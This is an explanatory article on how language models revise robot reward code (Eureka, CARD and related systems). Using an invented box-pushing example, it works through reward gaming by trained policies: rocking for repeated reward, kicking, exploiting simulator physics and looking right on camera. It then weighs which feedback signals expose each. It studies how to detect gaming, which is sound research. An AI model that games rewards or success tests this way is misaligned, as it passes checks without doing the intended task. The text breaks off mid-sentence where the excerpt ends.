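# What a language model sees when it revises a reward function, and which kinds of reward gaming each form of feedback reveals

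## How a language model revises a reward function

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that controls something, here a robot) learns by trial and error to collect more reward. In robotics, most of the trials happen in a physics simulator, and a short program computes the reward as a number at every step. Engineers have usually written that program by hand. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the results were sub-optimal. The paper proposes using a language model instead. The model writes the reward code, a simulated robot trains on it, and the model then reads a report on the outcome and revises the code. Researchers still use versions of this loop in 2026. How much the model can correct depends on what the report contains.

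### Reward code, return and task score

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines the usual mathematical setting, the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. The action changes the state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a number, the reward. For a robot, the state holds the positions and speeds of its joints and of nearby objects, and an action is a set of motor commands.

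A policy is a rule that turns states into actions; here the word stands for the behaviour that training produces from one particular reward code. One episode of a trained policy in the simulator is a rollout, and the sum of the rewards in that episode is its return. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, write the return with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

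G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The return is the plain sum of the rewards when γ = 1, and a γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. Ma and colleagues trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update.

In an invented task, a robot must use its hands to push a box 2 m to a mark on the floor. The reward code could look like this.

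```python
def reward(previous_distance, distance, arrived):
    progress = 10 * max(previous_distance - distance, 0)
    time_penalty = -0.5
    arrival = 50 if arrived else 0
    total = progress + time_penalty + arrival
    return total, {"progress": progress,
                   "time_penalty": time_penalty,
                   "arrival": arrival}
```

Each named term is a reward component. The first adds 10 for every metre the box moves towards the mark. The second subtracts 0.5 per step. The third adds 50 when the box reaches the mark, which also ends the episode. If the box never reaches it, the episode ends after 100 steps.

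The return does not measure how good this reward code is, because doubling every reward it gives would double the return without changing how the robot behaves. Comparing two versions of the code requires a measure that comes from neither of them, called the task score. For the box, it could be the share of episodes in which the box reaches the mark.

Training directly on the task score, without reward code, can fail because an untrained robot may never get the box to the mark. Every attempt then scores zero, and training has nothing to work with. Singh and colleagues found a further reason not to use the task score alone in a small experiment. Their agent lived on a 6 by 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its fitness (their name for the task score) rose by one for each step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat.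 Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, many produced fitter agents than the best reward based on hunger alone. All of these penalized thirst, and the useful size of the penalty lay in a narrow range. Rewards that made relief from thirst too valuable kept the agent well watered but left it with low fitness. So a useful reward often has to differ from the task score, but the extra terms can pull the agent away from the task.

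### The reward design problem

Singh and colleagues treated the choice of a reward as a search problem, and Ma and colleagues adapted their definition to program code. The problem has four parts. There is a world model, meaning the states, the actions and the rule by which actions change states. There is a space of possible reward functions. There is a learning algorithm L, which takes a reward function R and returns a policy L(R). And there is the task score F, which assigns a number to any policy. The goal is to find

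R* = argmax F(L(R)),

the reward function whose trained policy gets the highest task score. In the version for language models the search also starts from a sentence that describes the task. The designer may query F by submitting a policy and reading off its score, and has no other access to it.

In this formula, R appears only inside L, so reward code is good or bad only in combination with the algorithm that trains on it. Ma and colleagues note that the same reward can perform very differently with different optimizer settings. The formula also omits the task description. In the box task, that description includes "with its hands", but F measures only where the box ends up.

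Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) changed this part of the definition in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*. Their score function S takes the written instruction I as a second argument, so the goal is to find the R that maximizes S(L(R), I). A robot that kicks the box to the mark can have a perfect F but a poor S. A rating of how closely a rollout follows the instruction is called an alignment score. It is harder to obtain than F, which is often one line of code. Lee and colleagues use a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, to assess videos of the policy.

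### Eureka's loop

Eureka first gives the language model a task description, often a single line such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and the environment's source code without its reward. A script trims this code to the part that exposes the state variables. The model also receives general instructions to write Python code that returns the total reward and a dictionary of its components, as in the box code above, using only input variables that the environment provides.

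The language model (GPT-4 in the 2023 experiments) answers this prompt 16 times, and each answer is a candidate reward function. Some candidates crash, but because the model generates them independently, the chance that all of them crash falls exponentially as their number grows. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 candidates ran.

A policy is then trained with each working candidate in IsaacGym, a simulator that runs on graphics processors. Each candidate gets only one PPO run, so a good reward can rank below a worse one by chance in training. PPO runs with the settings that work well for the benchmark's hand-written rewards.

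F scores the resulting policies. The benchmarks supply F, and its form varies with the task. For a robot arm that opens a cabinet, F is 1 if the door's position exceeds 0.39 and 0 otherwise. For the humanoid, F is the distance gained since the previous step. PushBlock, a task in which two hands push two blocks to their goals, is similar to the invented box example. Its F is 1 when the left and right distances are both at most 0.1, and 0.5 when only the left one is. F does not depend on speed, so a hard shove and a careful push can get the same score.

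Only the candidate with the highest F goes forward. A program writes a report listing the winner's task score, episode length and the value of every component at regular points during training. The language model receives this report with the winning code and a request for a better version. Ma and colleagues call both the report and the step that uses it "reward reflection". A revision can change a constant or the mathematical form of a component, or add a component. The model writes 16 revisions, and the next round begins.

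After five rounds, Eureka returns the highest-scoring code from any round. Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times per environment, each time from a fresh start, generating up to 400 candidates per task. At each revision, the model's context contains the original instructions, the latest round's winning code and the report on that code, but nothing from earlier rounds.

The final reward codes got a higher F than expert-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks. Some of the gain came from revising, not just from generating more candidates. Ma and colleagues compared two rounds of 16 candidates with a single round of 32 first attempts, and the two rounds did better on both of their benchmarks. This comparison tests selection and feedback together. In a separate test, they cut the report down to the task score alone and also got worse results, which suggests that the content of the report matters.

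Eureka-style systems run thousands of training updates after every call to the language model, according to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), which proposes a method that needs less computation and no reinforcement learning. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses a smaller Eureka-style search as a baseline, with two rounds of two candidates instead of five rounds of 16, and GPT-6 Astra instead of GPT-4. In that version the agent also builds the evaluator and compares the candidates itself, without a fixed selection rule. In 2023 the benchmark supplied F, so the model that wrote the reward played no part in designing the test. *MLREF* (2026) keeps the larger loop but makes finer revisions. The model adds or deletes one module of the reward, modifies a module's code, or rewrites its code along with its specification.

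### Four kinds of gaming

Gaming means earning high reward, or passing the success test, in a way the designer did not intend. Much of the literature calls it reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, finds several distinct mechanisms under that name and argues against pooling them into one rate. The same caution makes sense for robots, since a report that reveals one mechanism may not reveal another.

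Suppose four training runs on the box code end in four policies. Policy A pushes the box as intended. B kicks it. C rocks it back and forth 50 times and is rewarded for 0.3 m of forward movement each time. D sinks its hand into the box, and the simulator ejects the box towards the mark.

| Policy | Steps | Progress | Time penalty | Arrival | Return | Box at the mark? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
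| A: pushes | 40 | 20 | −20 | 50 | 50 | yes |
| B: kicks | 10 | 20 | −5 | 50 | 65 | yes |
| C: rocks | 100 | 150 | −50 | 0 | 100 | no |
| D: sinks its hand in | 30 | 20 | −15 | 50 | 55 | yes |

B, C and D all outscore A. PPO updates the policy to increase its return, so a run that has found one of them gets no training signal to move back towards A.

C is a case of reward without success, in which the agent collects a reward component but never completes the task. The fault is in the `max` of the progress line, which rewards forward movement but does not penalise backward movement. Each two-step cycle gives the robot a reward of 3 and a penalty of 1, for a net gain of 2, while the box makes no net progress. C is not the best policy under this code, since rocking for 90 steps and then kicking would return 155. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv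 and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an early case of the same problem. An agent trained to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in a loop instead, repeatedly collecting a shaping reward, which is an extra reward intended to speed up learning. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) identifies "reward flooding" as one of two recurring failures in reward code that language models write in a single attempt. It also explains that bonuses repeated at every step are risky because they can favour long episodes and delay the end of the task.

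For C there is a known repair. If backward movement costs 10 per metre, C's return drops from 100 to −50, and the other three keep theirs, because none of them moves the box backward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to extra rewards that lack the form of this repaired term. The form is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

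where s and s′ are the states before and after a step and Φ, the potential, is any function of the state. For the box, Φ is −10 times the distance to the mark. The theorem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* is that an extra reward of this form leaves the best policy unchanged, and that any other form may change it unless one knows more about the environment. Wang and colleagues note that the rewards in their experiments do not keep to this form and so carry no such guarantee.

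The theorem's guarantee doesn't help against B, because it preserves whatever behaviour the rest of the reward already favours. Once backward movement is penalized, every policy that delivers the box earns 20 for progress and 50 for arrival, for a return of 70 minus half the number of steps. The fastest delivery therefore earns the most, and the fastest way to deliver the box is to kick it.

In B, the policy succeeds by the wrong means, passing the success test but violating the instruction. Lee and colleagues report a real case of this. They asked for a simulated humanoid that walks up to a package, stands behind it, keeps contact and gently pushes it to a target, but the reward code from a Eureka-style search produced a humanoid that threw the package there. The search used GPT-5, so the problem occurred even with a much stronger model than the GPT-4 of 2023. Eureka's report contains only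 numbers, and Lee and colleagues argue that different failures can look identical in it.

D is a simulator exploit, which is gaming that depends on a fault in the simulated physics. A simulator advances in small time steps, so two solid bodies can overlap briefly before it pushes them apart. If the push is too strong, the box shoots away. A real box would not do this, so D would fail on a real robot, though B might well work.

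The fourth kind is misleading appearance, in which behaviour looks right to whoever judges a video of it but is wrong. It depends on the camera as much as on the robot, and it can overlap with the other kinds. For example, D could pass for an ordinary push if it were filmed from behind, with the robot's body hiding its hands.

### Three questions for every form of feedback

A report can hold many sorts of information: error messages, success rates, curves of the components, records of single episodes, judgements of videos, comments from people. Each is a feedback channel. For any channel and any kind of gaming, one can ask:

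1. Does the gaming change anything in the report?
2. Does the reader have a standard by which the change looks wrong?
3. Does the revision remove it?

The reader is the language model that rewrites the code.

A report that contains only the success rate reveals C, whose rate is zero, but not B, whose rate is the same as A's. Eureka's choice among candidates has the same limit, because F ranks C last and leaves A, B and D tied. The policy that goes forward could therefore just as well be the kick.

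If the report also includes episode length, the kick changes it, because B takes 10 steps and A takes 40. A reader who knows how long a careful push takes may find 10 suspicious, but one without that knowledge will probably see an efficient robot. Eureka's loop makes the comparison harder still because it forwards only the winning candidate's report. If B wins, the model never sees A's 40 steps.

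Even a correct diagnosis can lead to a poor revision. Suppose the model recognizes the kick, reasonably blames the time penalty, and deletes that penalty. A, B and D now return 70 each. The kick has lost its advantage, but nothing in the reward discourages it, so a training run may still end with it. If the reward still doesn't penalize backward movement, C's return rises from 100 to 150. Something similar happened when Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic report with human comments. A complaint about squat jumps led to a humanoid that waddled like a duck, and the next complaint led to one that hopped on one foot.

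## Checks made before training: error messages and the ranking of stored episodes

Training is the slow step of the loop. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports average times of half an hour to four hours per training run on its robot-arm tasks. Two faster checks can come first. One runs the new reward code to see whether it crashes. The other applies the code to recorded episodes to see whether the good episodes earn more reward than the bad ones. Neither check trains a policy on the new code, so neither can show the behaviour the code will produce.

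### Code that crashes

In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 200 reward programs that GPT-4 had written for ten simulated manipulation tasks. Half of the prompts included a worked example from another task. Without an example, 13% of the programs failed to run: 6% used an attribute that belonged to a different class of object, 3% used an attribute that did not exist, 3% had faulty syntax or combined arrays of mismatched shape, and 1% called a function from the wrong package. With an example, 10% failed to run.

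Eureka tolerates such crashes because it writes enough candidates for at least one to run. Sun and colleagues' CARD writes one program at a time. It runs a brief test, discards a program that fails and prompts the model for a new one, up to ten times. It also tries to prevent errors by giving the model comments and type annotations for the environment's variables. Text2Reward returns the error message to the model until the program runs. Xie and colleagues report that this cut the error rate from 10% to near zero.

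*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar repair loop for a racing game. (This Ma is not the first author of the Eureka paper.) The system calls each new reward function on randomly sampled states and actions. If the function crashes, the system adds the error trace, the interpreter's record of where the program failed, to the prompt, and the model rewrites the function. This test covers only the lines that the sampled states reach. If the box code had an undefined variable in its arrival bonus, and no sampled state had the box at the mark, the code would pass the test and crash later during training.

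Sun and colleagues compared the crash rates of four methods on six Meta-World tasks and six ManiSkill2 tasks. L2R had the fewest crashes. In L2R, the model only chooses coefficients for reward terms that people have already written.

| Method | All 12 tasks | Meta-World | ManiSkill2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2R | 6% | 2% | 11% |
| Text2Reward | 48% | 48% | 47% |
| Eureka | 17% | 24% | 10% |
| CARD | 12% | 7% | 18% |

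CARD's advantage over Eureka comes entirely from Meta-World, and Eureka does better on ManiSkill2. CARD's figures also seem to come from very few programs. It needs three working programs per task (a first version and two revisions), and its failure rate on each task is 0, 1/4, 2/5 or 4/7, which matches three working programs plus zero, one, two or four failures. If so, the 12% is based on 44 programs in total, while Eureka wrote 96 for every task in the same comparison. The 48% for Text2Reward is far above the 10 to 13% that Xie and colleagues found without error feedback. Sun and colleagues used a later version of GPT-4 because OpenAI had withdrawn the earlier one, but it is unclear whether that explains the gap.

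CARD discards failed programs partly because, as Sun and colleagues warn, a model fixing an error may change the logic of the reward. They do not measure how often this happens. In the box task, suppose the model writes a progress term that gives reward only while `hand_contact` is true, but the environment supplies no such variable, so the program stops with an error. The shortest repair is to delete the condition. The repaired program runs, but it rewards a kick as much as a push.

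Starting over doesn't solve this, because programs that use the missing variable can't run and only drafts without it survive. A better response would be to add contact to the environment's variables or compute it from the positions of the hands and the box. A system that discards the error message may lose the only sign that contact data is missing.

This is a rare case in which an error message is relevant to gaming. The interpreter requires that names exist, types match and array shapes fit. The original box code meets these requirements, so it runs without error even though it rewards the rocking, the kick and the ejected box.

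Some simple mistakes also run without an error. Code that reads an attribute from the wrong object crashes only if that object lacks the attribute. The robot and the box both have a position, so code that measures the robot's distance to the mark instead of the box's will run, and it will train the robot to walk to the mark without the box. In one of CARD's examples, the first reward program for lifting a cube ran and produced a robot that gripped the cube without lifting it.

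### CARD's test on stored episodes

CARD keeps the episodes from earlier training runs. Each record lists states and actions, so a program can apply new reward code to an old episode and calculate the total reward it would have received, without any simulation or learning. Sun and colleagues call this test "trajectory preference evaluation", where a trajectory is the record of one episode.

The test divides the stored episodes into successes and failures. For an episode τ of |τ| steps, let

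r̄(τ) = (1/|τ|) Σ γᵗ rₜ

be its average reward per step under the new code. The code is order-preserving if

min r̄(success) > max r̄(failure),

that is, if the worst successful episode earns more per step than the best failed one. In practice CARD uses a looser version. It calculates how often successful episodes have a higher average than failed ones, and accepts the code if this share exceeds 0.8.

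If the code passes the ranking test, CARD trains with it, adds the new episodes to the stored ones, and gives the model reports on the training run and on single episodes. If the code fails, CARD skips training and sends the model the share of episode pairs ranked correctly, with one successful and one failed episode as examples. The first program always goes into training untested because there are no stored episodes yet. A later program can also go untested if every episode in the first run failed, because the test needs successes to compare with the failures.

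Sun and colleagues report a case from the cube-lifting task in which revised code failed the test. A successful episode of 104 steps had a return of −170.1, or −1.64 per step. A failed episode of 200 steps had a return of −33.4, or −0.17 per step. The model's diagnosis was that the penalties outweighed the reward for lifting. Its revision halved the penalties for distance and for large actions and raised the lifting weight from 2 to 10. The successful episode still scored lower, at −0.82 per step against −0.08 for the failed one.

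The successful episode's return halved exactly, to the last of more than a dozen printed digits. The lifting weight had risen fivefold and the gripping weight had not changed, so the return could halve exactly only if the episode earned nothing for lifting or gripping. Either the printed example is wrong, or CARD had stored an episode as a success even though the robot never lifted the cube. The model's analysis missed this and placed the lifting reward in the episode's last steps. The test cannot detect a false success label because it relies on those labels.

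There is limited evidence that the test improves rewards. In an experiment on three Meta-World tasks, CARD did best with all its forms of feedback. On a door-unlocking task, a first revision based on the training and episode reports had no effect. The next revision, made after feedback from the ranking test, added a large bonus for completing the task, and the success rate rose considerably. This is a single case, and a model might well add such a bonus without being shown a ranking.

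Applied to the box code, the test compares the following numbers (with γ = 1).

| Policy | Success? | Return | Steps | Reward per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: pushes | yes | 50 | 40 | 1.25 |
| B: kicks | yes | 65 | 10 | 6.50 |
| C: rocks | no | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| D: sinks its hand in | yes | 55 | 30 | 1.83 |

The lowest success, A, has 1.25, and the only failure, C, has 1.00. The code therefore passes, even though C has the highest return, which is what training optimizes. A's return is still lower than C's after discounting. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return from the start of the episode is about 34 for an even push and about 64 for the rocking.

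Sun and colleagues divide by length because in many tasks a success ends the episode, so a failed episode runs longer and can collect more reward as a result. They treat this as a distortion in the comparison. C's exploit depends entirely on it, because the rocking earns reward only while the episode continues. Dividing by length removes this advantage from the test, but it remains in training.

The test also counts both B and D as successes and never compares one success with another, so reward code can pass whether it favours the kick or the push.

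### The trajectory alignment coefficient

Asking a person which of two episodes is better avoids the dependence on a success label. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score based on such comparisons, the trajectory alignment coefficient. The person states a preference for each of several pairs of episodes. The reward function implies its own preference for each pair, namely the episode with the higher discounted return. The coefficient measures how well the two sets of preferences agree, using a standard rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b:

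σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, and Q the number on which they disagree. X counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y pairs that tie only for the person. With N pairs and no ties, the formula reduces to

σ = (2P − N)/N.

Agreement on 8 of 10 pairs gives a score of 0.6, and agreement on 5 of 10 gives 0, the average for a reward with random values.

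A reward function can score fairly high and still have a serious fault. Muslimani and colleagues describe a toy driving task in which a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A driver who crashes one time in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks that driver above a parked car. A person would probably prefer the parked car. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six comparisons among these four options, which gives a coefficient of 0.67. But if the agent cannot drive safely, its choice between staying parked and risking a crash depends on the one comparison that the reward function gets wrong.

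For the box, suppose a person ranks the push first, then the kick, the ejected box and the rocking. These four episodes form six pairs. The Gran Turismo system calculates the coefficient from the average reward per step, as CARD does in its test, instead of from the return, and this changes the result.

| Reward code | Order by return | Coefficient | Order by reward per step | Coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
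| Original | C, B, D, A | −0.67 | B, D, A, C | 0.33 |
| Backward movement penalized | B, D, A, C | 0.33 | B, D, A, C | 0.33 |

The coefficient computed from returns is strongly negative for the original code and rises when the code penalizes backward movement. Computed from per-step averages, it is 0.33 for both versions, so a filter that uses averages would not favor the repaired code. The two remaining disagreements are over how the push ranks against the kick and against the ejected box. CARD's test cannot detect either, because it never compares two successes.

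Muslimani and colleagues also proved that two harmless changes leave the coefficient as it was: multiplying all rewards by a positive number, and adding a potential-based term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over an endless episode, every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If both episodes in a pair start from the same distribution of states, their expected returns shift by the same amount and their order stays the same. The proof assumes endless episodes, but episodes in the box task end. There, the repaired progress term adds 20 to every delivery and nothing to C, so adding it can change the ranking.

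Two small user studies tested whether the coefficient helps people. In one 2025 study, 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for a variant of Singh and colleagues' grid with food and water. They picked the better reward 65% of the time when they saw the reward functions and an expert's ranking of 12 episodes, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. The set-up favoured the coefficient, because the "expert" ranking came from the same task score that decided which reward was better.

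In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task, in which another 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft on a pad. One author had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and each participant saw 15 of these pairs. All the participants could see the return their current weights gave each clip, but only six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on these six participants' final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of trials, compared with 20% for the other five.

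The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were tiny. The control group's five success rates averaged 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20, which is possible only if nearly all the success came from one participant. The work was laborious in both groups. Participants made an average of 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it.

Neither study had a language model revise the reward, and a single number may give a model little information for doing so. Two participants in the 2025 study disliked having the coefficient without a plot of the rankings because they found it too aggregated. A score of 0.33 on the box code does not identify the kick, but a list of the pairs on which the rankings differ would. The Gran Turismo system uses the coefficient only as a filter. It writes ten programs per round, runs training with the five that score highest, and leaves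 the coefficient out of the next prompt.

The Gran Turismo filter relies on preferences from a vision-language model that compares the trained agents, and early in the search there are too few of them. Ma and colleagues later tested the filter on all 400 preferences from their main experiment. They drew subsets of different sizes, calculated each program's coefficient from the subset, and checked whether the program with the higher coefficient had produced the agent that the vision-language model preferred. The predictions were clearly better than chance only with about 100 preferences. Each search gathered ten per round over four rounds, so its filter had at most 30 to use when the last round began, and Ma and colleagues conclude that it probably helped little. The filter may need more than 100, because the subsets came from the same 400 preferences they were used to predict.

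### Exploits that no stored episode contains

More preferences do not help if the stored episodes lack behaviour that the two programs reward differently. Suppose the episodes include pushes, kicks and robots that stand still, but none in which the box moves backward. The original box code and the repaired version then give every stored episode the same reward at every step, so no test on those episodes can distinguish them, whether it uses returns, averages, success labels or human preferences. Training can still reveal the difference, because a policy may start to move the box backward.

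Muslimani and colleagues warned more generally in 2025 that if the episodes come from a limited region of states and actions, the coefficient may not reveal that a reward is misaligned elsewhere. They suggest collecting episodes from agents partly trained on different reward functions, so that the behaviours vary. On their grid, coefficients from 12 episodes correlated highly with those from 1,200. This suggests that a small number of episodes may be enough, but the grid has only a few positions and two needs, while a humanoid robot has far more unrecorded ways to earn reward.

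Even a perfect score would not rule out reward gaming. In their 2026 paper, Muslimani and colleagues replaced the count of agreements with a smooth function, tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)), so that gradient descent can train a reward model on the preferences directly. Here G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two episodes, and α controls the function's steepness. They proved that for very large α, with error-free preferences and a sufficiently flexible model, the best rewards are exactly those that agree with the person on every pair in the data. Such a reward could still allow the rocking exploit if no pair contains it.

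CARD's growing collection of episodes helps with exploits that have already occurred. Once a training run has produced the rocking, later programs can be tested on its episodes, although the per-step comparison may still miss the fault. A revision that adds a new bonus can create a new exploit, and the stored episodes may not include it because the older code did not reward it.

### How early a comparison can be trusted

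Training briefly on each candidate reward function allows new behaviour to appear. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compare candidates partway through training. It copies a partly trained policy, trains one copy under each candidate for a short time and evaluates all the copies with the same task score. Since the copies share a starting point, luck in earlier training cannot favour one candidate. The method repeats the comparison at several stages and relies on a winner only if its margin is clear and repeated comparisons give the same result. The extra training grows with the number of stages, the number of candidates and the length of each trial, so the method suits small sets of candidates, and most of the experiments use three.

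The main task was opening a cabinet with a robot arm. Early in training, the rankings were unstable or favoured a dense reward, one that gives frequent feedback on partial progress. Later, a reward closer to the real task ranked first and stayed there. An early check could therefore have rejected the reward that was better in the long run. When the ranking became informative depended on the task and trial length. Wu and colleagues explain that a weak policy may not yet have reached the states in which the rewards differ. The same applies to stored episodes. If the robot never touches the box in any of them, the progress and arrival terms are zero and have no effect on the ranking.

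Wu and colleagues then trained with the dense reward for a short warm-up before switching to the later reward. Over eight runs, the peak success score averaged 0.39 and the final score 0.16, compared with 0.22 and 0.02 for training on the later reward from the start. Part of the gain at the peak may come from additional computation, because extending training on the later reward alone by the same amount raised its peak to 0.34, though its final score stayed at 0.02. Doubling the warm-up lowered the peak to 0.23, so the timing of the switch mattered.

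The same warm-up raised peak success from 0.21 to 0.64 in one set of candidates written by language models, but only from 0.15 to 0.21 in another. Results varied widely between runs, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that a warm-up helps in general. Every method reached the maximum on a ball-balancing task, and none achieved meaningful success on a cube-stacking task, so peak success could not be used to choose a reward for either task.

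For the box, a short trial could reveal the rocking if the policy has time to discover it, but not the kick, because a kick gets the same task score as a push.

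## Success rate, return and episode length

After training, a program can measure how often a policy succeeds, how much reward it collects and how long its episodes last. The simulator produces these numbers with almost no extra computation. They summarize many episodes, so the language model can learn that a policy does badly without learning what the robot did.

### How the numbers reach the model

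Eureka runs many copies of the environment in parallel. At regular intervals during training, a script averages the task score and the episode length over these copies. For each measure, the language model reads ten averages, followed by the maximum, mean and minimum over the whole run.

The label on a score can misdescribe what the score measures. Ma and colleagues print one report for a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation, in which `success_rate` climbs from 0.00 to 8.83. The value can exceed 1 because the score for this task is a count of consecutive successes, not a rate. For the humanoid, forward speed is labelled `consecutive_successes` and starts at −0.05. The published prompts do not define the score, so the model has to infer its meaning from the values and the task description.

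Eureka's report shows the model the average value per step of each reward component, but not the return. One humanoid component is e raised to the height of the torso. Its printed value of 3.27 is consistent with a height of about 1.2 m, whereas a sum over 130 steps would exceed 400. To estimate the return, the model would have to combine the components and multiply by the episode length. In the box task, the push receives more reward per step than the rocking, so it looks better until the model accounts for the number of steps.

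The prompt also includes advice on interpreting the numbers. If the success rate stays near zero, the model must rewrite the entire reward function. The prompt does not suggest comparing the success rate with the reward.

### Return that rises while success stays flat

That comparison is useful for policy C, which rocks the box back and forth. The table lists policy C with the push and a robot that never touches the box.

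| Policy | Success rate | Return | Episode length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never touches the box | 0 | −50 | 100 |
| C: rocks | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| A: pushes | 1 | 50 | 40 |

The idle robot and the rocking robot have the same success rate and episode length, and only their returns differ. The idle robot has found nothing in the reward to learn from, so the code may need to reward an easier first step. That would not help the rocking robot, which has learned exactly what the code rewards. Eureka advises rewriting the entire reward function in both cases.

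During training, C's return would climb from about −50 to 100 while its success rate stayed at zero. Reward without success is the only one of the four kinds of gaming that these numbers show so clearly.

The pattern still isn't proof of gaming, because a robot that has learned only the first half of a task can produce it too. Ma and colleagues print a report on a human-written reward for a task in which two hands pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The reward subtracts the fingers' distances from the two handles and adds a bonus for bringing the spout to the bucket. The printed components sum to an average of −1.40 per step at the first snapshot and −0.21 at the second, with little change afterwards, and success never exceeded 0.01. The hands had moved closer to the handles and then stopped improving. The same code would have given between 0 and 1.5 per step for holding the spout at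 the bucket with the fingers near both handles. This policy therefore earned less than it would have by getting further in the task, whereas C earns twice as much as a successful push. A failed episode that earns more than a successful one is stronger evidence of gaming than a rising return alone.

Reward can also grow faster than the task score for a harmless reason. The humanoid reward with the torso-height component also had a component equal to e raised to the forward speed. Between the seventh and tenth snapshots, this component rose by 38% while the task score rose by 4%, which is about what the exponential would produce from a small gain in speed. A task score that stalls or falls is therefore better evidence of gaming than a large gap between the growth of the reward and that of the score.

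*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes capability thresholds at which an agent's behaviour changes and its true reward drops sharply. A weak learner might never discover the rocking, so seeing no gaming when training one learner doesn't guarantee that a stronger one won't game the reward. The paper proposes anomaly detection to find aberrant policies and offers several baseline detectors.

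When a system takes the score also matters. In Eureka's printed examples, a candidate's score is the highest average reached during training. Suppose a run learns to push the box and reaches a success rate of 0.9, then discovers the rocking and falls to zero. The candidate is still ranked by its score of 0.9, although the ten snapshots show the fall.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) rebuilds earlier systems in a common framework, BIRD, and measures how 30 design choices affect their benchmark scores. One choice is a different rule, in which the system scores the saved copy of the policy that earned the highest return under its own reward code. In the example, that copy would be the rocking policy, and its score of zero would count against the code. This rule was one of only four choices that clearly helped, while taking the maximum score over training showed no clear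 benefit. The experiment measured only benchmark scores, so it is unknown whether the rule helped by catching gaming.

### Scores that are incomplete or missing

Comparing return with success reveals reward gaming only if the task score comes from outside the reward code. Suppose the language model also wrote the success test, and the test measured the total distance the box moves forward. C would score 15 m and A only 2 m, so C's return and score would rise together.

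An independent score covers only what its author chose to measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call this compression, meaning that an evaluator gives different behaviours the same score. Their survey is about language models, but the box task has the same problem because the push, the kick and the ejected box each count as a success.

Eureka's benchmarks contain several scores of this kind. The humanoid's score measures only forward progress, so an awkward or dangerous gait doesn't lower the score unless it slows the robot down. In the kettle task, the policy succeeds when the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, even if no water leaves the kettle. Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks that BIRD uses, counts an episode as a success if the arm meets the goal condition on at least one step, so an episode would pass even if the object slid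 through the goal and out the other side.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives more recent evidence from simulated humanoids that had to walk or crawl and were scored by the reward supplied with the benchmark. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference level, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Only two people rated the videos, both of them authors. But the paper also scored two hand-scripted policies, which needed no training. One hopped while facing backward and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much as the nine trained ones. The fault is therefore in the score, and better training would not remove it. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

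In these cases the return and the score both rise, so the warning sign disappears. Such a report gives the model good reason to keep the reward code and perhaps strengthen whatever produced the result.

Some tasks have no benchmark score. BIRD includes 12 systems that revise reward code after training a policy. Nine have access to the benchmark score during the search, but Text2Reward, the Gran Turismo system and Lee and colleagues' system do not use it. If the return were the only measure, C's rise from −50 to 100 would look like successful learning. Human preferences can serve as the outside standard, although Muslimani and colleagues warn that their alignment measure may mislead if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person wants.

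Episode length is a poor substitute because its meaning changes with the task. When a robot balances a pole, the score is how long the episode lasts, so longer is better. The robot hand's episodes grew from 7 steps to about 400 as it learned, presumably because it stopped dropping the object. In the box task, a shorter episode normally means a faster delivery, so the kick and the ejected box both look efficient.

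Episode length can be more useful when compared with a physical limit. If the robot's hands can move at most 0.1 m per step, carrying the box 2 m takes at least 20 steps, so a box delivered in 10 must have travelled without them. This check exposes the kick but not the ejected box, which takes 30 steps. The language model could do the calculation if it knew the limit, but Eureka's standard advice does not include it.

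### Feedback with the score alone

Ma and colleagues tested how much the rest of the report adds to the score. They ran Eureka on its nine Isaac tasks with only the snapshots of the task score as feedback. To compare tasks with different units, they used the normalized score

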